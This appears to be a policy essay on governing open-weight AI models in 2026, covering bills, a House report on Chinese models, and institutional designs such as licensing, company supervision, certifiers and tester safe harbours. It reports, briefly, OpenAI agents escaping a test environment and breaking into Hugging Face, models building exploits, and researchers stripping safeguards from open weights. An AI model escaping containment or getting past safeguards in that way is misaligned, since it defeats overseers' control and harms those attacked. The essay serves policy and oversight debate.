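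Some risk may also shift to untested models. Attackers prefer unmonitored tools, whatever the testing rules are. A company with a valuable closed model is unlikely to give it away to avoid a voluntary test. But a business choosing between an American closed model and a cheaper open one faces no penalty for picking the untested model, and may assume the government has checked both.

Hedlin suggests that the government promise a reward, funded with tens of billions of dollars, for any American open-weight model that meets set standards of performance and safety, and pay it only on delivery. This would solve the problem of competition with untested Chinese models, because developers would gain something by taking the test. He also wants federal agencies to prefer secure American open models when they need to customize a model or run it themselves.

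Hedlin opposes banning open weights because he expects Chinese models would then take over the market. He thinks open models need their own safety rules, and that the United States and China would agree more easily on such rules if both had advanced open models to regulate. That is plausible, although China would still have to accept limits on a strategy that has won its developers many foreign users.

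### Two bills with opposite aims

Supporters of open models have sought help from Congress through the Open-Source AI Leadership Act. Legislation of this kind advanced in early September. It would promote the adoption of American open-source models and publicize the risks of using Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Publicizing risks could be useful if the warnings were based on test results, and CAISI would be the obvious body to supply them. Users would learn little about what a model does from a warning based only on its country of origin.

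The House "kill switch" bill dates from 23 July, shortly after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that the bill would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. This could work within hours for a closed model, but for an open model the government could at best order American companies to stop hosting it. The shutdown requirement in California's SB 1047 had the same problem.

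As far as is known, neither bill had become law by the start of December. Both will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless they pass first. If they lapse, their supporters would have to reintroduce them.

### The House report on Chinese open models

On 20 November, two House committees, chaired by Republicans Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese models. Their report, posted by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), compares these models with Huawei's network equipment, which Congress paid $5 billion to remove. The chairmen expect models to be harder to trace than that equipment, because a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product.

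The investigation examined three companies closely. Airbnb uses Alibaba models in customer support, and DoorDash has deployed several families of Chinese models, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built its own model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that Anysphere has told the committees it may phase out Chinese models because of geopolitical risk.

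The chairmen accept that companies choose these models because they are cheap, easy to customize and nearly as good as the best American ones. They blame this partly on the lack of a competitive American open-weight model. They also warn that the supply may not last. Some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models.

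The committees' most serious evidence concerns hacking. In September, an unnamed American developer reported that the newest open model from Z.ai (which the committees call Zhipu, its older name) could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview. The committees conclude that it is no longer safe to assume a six-month American lead in areas such as cybersecurity. Mythos Preview appeared in April, so the implied lag is five months, within the range AISI had measured in July. AISI could not predict then whether open models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview had made, but if the developer's report is right, an open model now has.

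Epoch AI's index gave a more cautious estimate, placing Z.ai's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on hacking overall, though the lag could be shorter on one skill. The American developer may also have an interest in stressing the danger from a foreign competitor. But the National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent, called Z.ai's model the most capable open-weight model for cyber operations released so far. The exemption has therefore not stopped federal scientists from assessing open models.

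The committees point to South Korea as a warning. Attackers broke into several large banks and other financial institutions there within days in late September and early October. Press accounts cited by the committees say the attackers used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. The example shows that criminals can use open models against well-defended targets, but determining how much the model contributed would require knowing what the attackers could have done without it.

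The report's 12 recommendations include banning Chinese models from federal systems and from work on federal contracts, which would extend an October order that removed DeepSeek from civilian agencies. They also include removing the models from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure and stopping agencies' cybersecurity grants from paying for them. These measures could protect American organizations from a model with hidden flaws, but they would do nothing to stop attacks like those in South Korea, where the model could be used against banks whether or not they had installed it.

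The committees also recommend a national initiative for American open-weight models, which would help with both problems. It would combine public computing power, lawful access to American frontier models for training, and shared evaluation facilities. Developers could have their models tested at those facilities before release, and the government could make testing a condition of support. However, the committees warn that ordinary evaluations may miss differences in how Chinese models behave, so a good test result would not rule out hidden behaviour.

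### After the midterm elections

Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress on 3 November 2026, by 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Garbarino and Moolenaar will therefore lose their chairmanships in January, and their recommendations will depend on Democrats or on a Republican administration that has been promoting open models.

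The new majorities cannot pass AI laws alone. Most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, and overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of each house, which in the House is 290 votes if all 435 members vote. Trump can therefore block a mandatory testing law unless many Republicans support it.

Committees can investigate without such a majority, and incoming Democratic chairs have promised to examine AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents. They could also demand the August framework and the test reports that CAISI stopped publishing. The White House might resist, but if a committee obtained the framework, it could determine what the exemption covers.

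Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, is revising the FRONTIER Act and may proceed without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte. Her version would require more reporting of safety incidents. It would also require audits and disclosure when companies use AI to build new models with little human involvement. It would override state AI laws only where they are less strict, so stricter rules in California, New York and Illinois could remain. A new bipartisan caucus plans to help write AI bills and to respond quickly when AI systems malfunction.

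The Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has asked Congress to give the government authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. For an open model, officials would have to use that authority before the developer published the weights, so Congress would also have to make sure that officials saw the model early enough to act.

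## Proposals for an institution that could oversee open development

No public body both routinely tests open-weight models before release and has the power to withhold the weights. CAISI depends on developers' cooperation, and the EU's AI Office is not required to test models before release. Since 2023, researchers, companies and campaigners have proposed institutions that might do more, and most of their proposals follow one of five designs.

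| Design | Staff and money | What it would see | What it could stop | What stays free to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing regulator | Government | Risk assessments, test results and perhaps training plans | The release of a frontier model, and perhaps its training | Models below the threshold |
| Supervisor of large companies | Government examiners with their own budget | Models, safety practices and internal use | Training, internal use or release, subject to a court | Models from companies that are too small to qualify |
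| Private certifiers | Private bodies that the government authorizes | What developers show them in return for legal protection | Nothing directly, but they can refuse a certificate | Everything, though without a certificate developers get no protection |
| Public laboratory | Scientists, with money from several governments | Its own models | Its own releases | Most of its own work, and everything other developers make |
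| Sharing among approved developers | A mixed board of officials, academics and civil society | The code and methods of approved developers | Access for anyone who does not meet its standards | Little beyond the approved group |

### Licences for the most capable models

The agency that Altman proposed in 2015 would mainly have observed. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) described a regulator that could also refuse permission. Its contributors came from universities, think tanks and AI companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They did not choose an agency for the job, but they wanted governments to recruit more AI experts.

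A developer would need a deployment licence before making a frontier model widely available, much as a drug company must complete tests before selling a medicine. A development licence would apply earlier, because thieves can steal weights before release and companies use new models internally. It could require protection against theft and a risk assessment before each training run. The United States already regulates some research this way. Experimental aircraft need a special certificate before anyone may test them, and most people who hold certain dangerous pathogens must register with the government and accept inspections.

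Anderljung and colleagues thought licensing was justified only for activities that could cause large-scale harm and that milder rules could not control. In 2023 they feared it would be excessive for that year's models. The hacking results of 2026 strengthen the case for licensing, although breaking into a simulated network is still some way from causing large-scale harm.

One proposal for open weights is based on a practice in computer security, where researchers keep a newly found flaw secret until the software's maker has a fix ready. A developer would hold back a frontier model's weights until it could show that release was safe. But an embargo on a software flaw ends when the fix comes out, and no single fix makes a dangerous model safe to release. Unless the regulator specified in advance what evidence would justify release, the embargo could become permanent.

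OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) proposed an international authority modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. The authority would inspect the most powerful AI systems, require audits, and restrict how widely developers could deploy them. Companies would first adopt parts of the scheme voluntarily, and individual countries could then make it law. OpenAI wanted to exempt companies and open-source projects below "a significant capability threshold" from licences and audits. It did not explain who would pay for the authority or where the threshold would be.

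OpenAI suggested that the threshold could measure either capability or resources such as compute. The choice matters for open models such as Kimi K2.5, which are very capable for the compute they used. A licence to train would have to depend on compute or spending, because there is no model to test yet, while a licence to release could depend on test results.

### The fear that licences concentrate power

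Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of fast.ai, replied to Anderljung and colleagues in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (July 2023). He argued that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model is harmless, just as nobody can guarantee that a computer is. A regulator that insists on safety would therefore let the public use only a restricted online service, while a few companies keep the full model. Howard expected those companies' lead to grow, because their staff could study the model, fine-tune it and use it to build the next one. Others who want that power would steal the weights, or seek positions in the companies and government departments that control them. He thought the licensing board might become the most powerful group in the world.

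The first step of this argument is too strong. Instead of demanding proof that a model is harmless, a regulator could ask whether a hostile expert with the weights could do much more damage than before, which is roughly what OpenAI asked about gpt-oss. Some open models would pass. Anderljung and colleagues also wanted to judge danger by marginal risk, so a licence would be easier to get once a similar model was already available.

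The leading companies' access to their own models has not yet given them a runaway lead, since open models were only about four months behind in early 2026. This is only weak evidence against Howard, because no country had introduced the licensing he feared, and open releases may have helped keep the gap small.

Others suspect the companies' motives. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that critics such as David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, see a risk of regulatory capture, in which safety rules end up protecting the largest companies from competitors. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute Europe, interviewed for Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, thinks many of the companies' concerns are sincere but notes that cheaper models threaten their business. An industry letter posted by Microsoft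 (2026) argues that depending on a few closed models is also a security risk, because a break-in or malfunction at one provider would affect everyone.

Anderljung and colleagues, who support licensing, warned that regulation can strengthen established companies. They suggested subsidies to help smaller developers comply, and waiting periods before former regulators could work for the companies they had supervised. Amodei denies that Anthropic wants to eliminate its open competitors. In a statement quoted in Shepard and Eastland's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing*, he wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open weights. He calls open models without dangerous capabilities a "public good", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic, Nvidia and Big AI*.

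Subsidies would reduce the cost of applying for a licence but would not stop officials from favouring a familiar company. Published criteria, short deadlines and a right of appeal would do more to prevent that.

The dispute over the FRONTIER Act shows how hard it is to reassure open developers. The blogger thezvi reported in *AI #179 Part 2* that the bill's full licensing scheme would apply only to companies with very large revenues and AI spending. An early critic accepted that this would not kill open source, but feared that the regulator could later move the thresholds. thezvi, who had not yet analysed the whole bill, replied that no law can both allow anyone to upload any open model and deal with catastrophic hacking risks.

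He is right about the conflict, but the critic's worry is reasonable. Congress could let the regulator raise the thresholds but not lower them. Small developers would then know that the licensing scheme wouldn't be extended to them, but the scheme would miss dangerous models as they became cheaper to train.

### Supervising companies instead of models

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, proposes that a law's coverage depend on the developer. The law might cover a company based on its annual spending on AI research or computing power. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimated that five to ten American firms were building frontier systems at the time.

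Critics of training-compute thresholds mainly argue that training compute is a poor and increasingly unclear measure of what a model can do. OpenAI's o1-mini outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics in 2024, but almost certainly took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. After training, models like it also perform better when given more computing power to work through a question. Lawmakers would have to decide whether to count failed training runs and computer-generated data, and each American state could decide differently. Companies could then design their models to stay just below the threshold.

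Company-based regulation can also cover risks that are not specific to any one model, such as the theft of research secrets or sabotage by an employee. Ball and Ramakrishnan left open what duties the companies should have.

Regulating companies rather than individual models could cover open models trained with too little compute to meet a legal threshold. For example, gpt-oss-120b cost roughly $4.2 million to train, which would pay for about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP at Clark's estimate of $70 million for 10²⁶ FLOP. A law with a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would not cover the model, but a law covering OpenAI as a company could require OpenAI to test it.

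In August 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) published *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a detailed plan for federal supervision. The plan covers developers that have both spent at least $100 million on training in the past year and started training a model with at least 10²⁶ FLOP. It keeps the kind of compute threshold that Ball and Ramakrishnan criticized, although ARI wants the regulator to review the threshold regularly and eventually replace it with a measure of capability.

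Government examiners would test the models and inspect the company's safety practices, much as the Federal Reserve keeps standing teams to supervise the largest banks. ARI wants both because a test can reveal that a model has crossed a danger threshold without the company responding, while an inspection can reveal that the company never ran the test. The examiners would also decide whether the company's safety framework was good enough, a decision California's SB 53 leaves to the company.

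In an emergency, senior officials could halt training, internal use or release. Their order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. These limits are a good safeguard against the kind of discretion that Commerce used against Anthropic in June 2026.

ARI does not mention open weights. Its emergency power would contain them only if officials acted before a company published them. Examiners who worked with the company throughout the year would be more likely to hear of a planned release in time than officials who depended on a formal notice.

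ARI's plan burdens newcomers less than a general licence would, because a company has no duties until it is large. But it leaves out small companies with capable models. A start-up that spent $10 million on computing power at Clark's price could train an open model with about 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, well below both of ARI's thresholds. If the model were trained on a larger model's output, it might match models that cost far more to train. Replacing the compute threshold with a capability test would not extend the plan to this start-up unless ARI also dropped the spending test.

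### Private certifiers and their clients

Dean Ball also proposed a voluntary system in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The government would authorize several private bodies to check whether AI developers met a high standard of care. Developers that joined would gain protection from some lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Ball doubted that a single government regulator could adapt quickly enough, and wanted the private bodies to try competing approaches. California's SB 813 was based on a similar exchange of legal protection for voluntary oversight.

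Protection from misuse claims would be especially valuable to an open developer. The business groups that fought SB 1047 feared this kind of liability. But Ball acknowledged that open developers could not guarantee several of the safeguards he had in mind. In 2025 he thought the benefits of frontier open models probably outweighed their marginal risks, but he thought this could change. He left that judgment to the future system of governance.

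Different certifiers could therefore reach different conclusions about the same release, and a developer that wanted to publish its weights would have a strong incentive to choose the most permissive certifier. Ball wanted certifiers to compete partly on cost, so developers would presumably pay them, and a certifier that refused too many certificates would lose customers. His proposal included safeguards against a "race to the bottom" and government oversight of the certifiers.

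ARI is more cautious about private auditors, or "independent verification organizations". Government examiners would do all the examinations at first. If enough qualified auditors appeared, the government and an auditor of the developer's choice would both examine each developer. Later, two auditors could share most of the work, one chosen by the developer and one by the government. The government would always do some examinations itself to check the auditors' results.

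Under ARI's plan, developers would pay fees into a fund run by the regulator, and the fund would pay the auditors. ARI would also rotate auditors and limit the share of income an auditor could earn from one developer. That limit would be hard to set in such a small market. If five developers each bought the same amount of work, an auditor would have to work for all five to keep each client at 20% of its income.

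The two plans differ most on liability. Ball offers legal protection to persuade developers to join, whereas ARI makes examination compulsory and gives developers no legal protection for passing. ARI's approach is safer for open weights, because if a certifier wrongly approves a release under Ball's plan, victims of misuse may be unable to sue the developer, and nobody can recall the copies.

### A public laboratory

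Most of the expertise these institutions need is inside the companies they would supervise. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) reports that nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power is privately owned, and nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector. Academics who need computing power often have to get it from companies, which affects the questions they study.

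In 2023, LAION, a German non-profit that publishes open datasets, petitioned for an international public laboratory modelled on CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that European governments jointly fund. LAION wanted it to have at least 100,000 advanced chips and to train open models. Experts would run it, and democratic institutions in the participating countries would oversee it. Riskier work would take place in laboratories with defined security levels, as in biology.

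The scale would have been enormous. Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million chip-hours, which 100,000 similar chips could in principle supply in 21 hours. Running those chips for a year at $2 per chip-hour would cost about $1.75 billion.

Later plans adopted parts of this idea. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for AI "gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced chips, and likened the project to CERN. The gigafactories are partnerships with private companies, so public funding alone would not make the resulting models public. California's CalCompute is a much smaller plan to provide computing power. The ATOM Project, whose supporters include Howard and Hugging Face's Clem Delangue, campaigns for "American Truly Open Models". It shares LAION's interest in open models but is a national campaign rather than an international laboratory, and its stated aims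 include research, market share and a secure American supply of AI.

LAION's laboratory would have had its own conflict of interest. Its scientists would have had to decide when a model was too dangerous to publish, even though the laboratory's purpose was to publish models and their reputations would have depended on doing so. Security levels would have helped contain a dangerous model, but the scientists would still have had to decide whether to release it.

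Supporters can reply that elected governments would oversee the laboratory and that outsiders could check its work. LAION's experience with its image dataset LAION-5B supports the second point, but also shows its limits. Because the dataset was public, Stanford researchers could discover in 2023 that it linked to images of child sexual abuse, but people had made copies before LAION took it offline.

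The laboratory would need a separate body to test its models and approve their release, under the same rules that apply to private companies. Governments would have to fund that body separately, so that the laboratory's directors could not threaten its budget after an unwelcome result.

### Sharing only among approved developers

"Regulated source" is a proposed middle way between publishing everything and keeping it secret. A board of officials, academics and civil society representatives would set standards for uses of AI and for the organizations behind them. Organizations that met the standards would have to share code and other knowledge with one another, but not with the public. A company would gain less by racing ahead, because its approved competitors would soon have the same methods. The closest existing model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, although it does not redistribute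 private technology.

Critics replied that the proposal would centralize power more than today's closed companies do. Anyone can now develop a model and keep it secret, but under this scheme they would need a board's permission. Supporters answered that more organizations would have the most advanced methods than if one company kept them, provided that the standards were fair and the board helped newcomers meet them. That could work if many applicants qualified, but if only three companies did, the scheme would mostly protect those three.

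Critics also expected the shared material to leak. Meta's LLaMA is a discouraging precedent. Meta offered its weights only to researchers who applied for access in February 2023, and users had posted them on several websites within a week, as Anderljung and colleagues recount. A defender of regulated source compared the weights to private encryption keys, which organizations generally manage to protect. But a key works even if very few people can see it, while shared code is useful only if many engineers can. If each of 20 organizations independently had a 5% chance of a leak in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be:

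1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

Regulated source also gives up more open research than the other designs, because scientists outside the group could no longer check its methods. A narrower version that restricted only dangerous weights to approved researchers would allow the careful sharing that the AI Diffusion Rule made difficult.

### Antitrust protection in exchange for open releases

Some proposals would give companies legal protection in return for something the public wants, rather than create a new regulator. One concerns antitrust law, which forbids competitors from making agreements that unfairly limit competition.

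*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that on 12 September 2026 Amodei asked for a waiver to let rival laboratories discuss joint limits on the pace of AI development. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that courts could treat such limits as an agreement to restrict output, and that existing legal protections for joint research only partly cover them. The government withdrew its general guidance on cooperation between competitors in December 2024.

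Fear of antitrust law may already have limited safety work. Lawfare notes that OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, but only those already released, possibly to avoid scrutiny from regulators. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) argues for legal reforms that would let laboratories cooperate on safety.

In October 2026, Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer proposed a condition for this protection. Under the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*, laboratories could cooperate on safety and on preventing the theft and distillation of their models. In return, they would publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model had passed an independent risk evaluation. The Manhattan Institute's *New Policy Memo* adds that these models should compete with China's.

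Proponents want models released on a schedule because businesses cannot plan around occasional releases. Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, compared with 36.5% for American ones. Chinese developers also attach fewer conditions. Two very permissive licences covered 81% of their releases with more than 20 billion parameters, compared with 29% of similar American releases. If American companies published better models, many hosting firms could offer them, and competition would push the price towards the cost of computing.

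The bargain would give the public something in return for allowing powerful companies to cooperate. That matters because cooperation on safety can exclude competitors. *The “Safety” Cartel*, by aicentral, points out that a company that helps set a safety threshold influences whether and when a rival can release its model. Open releases would create more competition below the frontier, but they would not prevent the largest companies from agreeing on standards that suit them. Such releases could also take customers from American start-ups that already struggle to raise money for open models.

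Gupta, Fuller and Speer accept that few models are suitable. A model has to be good enough to replace a Chinese one, safe enough to publish, and unlikely to reveal the company's most valuable methods. As open models become better at hacking, a competitive model may fail the safety test. The law would then have to specify whether the company kept its antitrust protection. Losing it would give the company a reason to seek a lenient evaluator, but keeping it would let the company avoid open releases by submitting models that were bound to fail.

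*Position* (2025) proposes a milder requirement that frontier laboratories release small "analog" models resembling their large closed ones. Researchers could study these openly and test safety methods on them. The small models would reveal less and pose less danger, but businesses would probably not choose them over the best Chinese models.

### Legal protection for outside testers

Independent researchers who test closed models also need legal protection. Companies' terms of service often forbid attempts to get past a model's safeguards, so a researcher who looks for weaknesses may lose an account or face a lawsuit. In 2024 a group led by Shayne Longpre of MIT asked companies to promise not to sue researchers who tested their models in good faith and reported problems responsibly, and not to suspend those researchers' accounts.

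If a company alone decided what counts as good faith, it could exclude its harshest critics. Longpre and his colleagues suggested that universities or non-profits could vet the researchers instead. A legal safe harbour would give stronger protection than a company's promise, which the company could withdraw after an embarrassing result.

Researchers who download open weights have no account that a developer could suspend, but they can still break licence terms or the law, especially if they remove a model's safeguards to see what it can do. A safe harbour could protect them if they kept the altered model secure, reported serious dangers privately first, and did not publish the altered weights. The last condition would distinguish researchers who measure how easily safeguards fail from people who distribute models without them.

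Such a law would cost little, leave research unrestricted, and fit with any of the larger institutions. But it would not give researchers access to a model before its release or any power to delay the release.

### Copies in other countries

None of these institutions could fully control developers in countries that had not joined. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* shows how quickly an alternative can appear with the example of Z.ai, which released GLM-5.2 on 13 June 2026, the day after Commerce restricted foreigners' access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable. R Street puts GLM-5.2 within one percentage point of leading American models at about a fifth of the price. CAISI found a larger gap, but American licensing could not have stopped the release.

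In 2023, OpenAI proposed an international authority, which would work only if the countries with the most advanced developers joined. Amodei wants the United States to restrict sales of advanced chips to China and prevent large-scale distillation, to make it harder for developers beyond the reach of American law to build the strongest models. This would more likely delay those models than stop them. Howard thought even limits on computing power would fail, because volunteers could combine their home computers to train a model. So far, though, the leading open models have come from companies with large clusters, which governments can find more easily than home computers.

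The Manhattan Institute's proposed bargain would make American models more attractive. A hospital might then choose a model that had passed an independent test, but criminals could still download untested models.

### Regulating uses instead of development

Howard's alternative was to regulate how people use models instead of regulating developers. Someone who used a model to commit fraud would be held responsible for it, but the model's developer would not. A company that connected AI to sensitive infrastructure would have to disclose this and, in some cases, pass a safety check first. Governments would also secure dangerous equipment, such as machines that print DNA.

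These rules would leave researchers free to publish all AI research. They would also apply to foreign models, since a power company in Ohio has to obey American law wherever its model comes from. The Wilson Center's *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI* makes a similar argument about biological and other weapons. A would-be attacker needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information from a model, and governments can control some of these directly.

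Ball and Ramakrishnan, however, warn that rules on how AI is used can be more burdensome than rules on models. Rules on models apply to a few frontier developers, who can afford lawyers, but a law on uses may affect every school and shop that adopts AI. The extra cost may discourage schools and shops from using AI, which would also harm the developers.

Use-based rules are weakest against people who intend to break the law. A hacker will not disclose that he has connected a model to somebody else's network, and the police may never identify him. He also needs no special material that a supplier could refuse to sell him, unlike someone who wants to make a pathogen.

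Howard also argued that developing a model cannot be harmful, because a model does nothing until someone uses it. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 makes development hard to separate from use. About 1,200 of OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment, and roughly 95% of them ran on an internal research model. OpenAI was using the model, but only to find out what it could do. A law about AI in hospitals or power stations would not have covered that test, but ARI's examiners could have inspected it beforehand.
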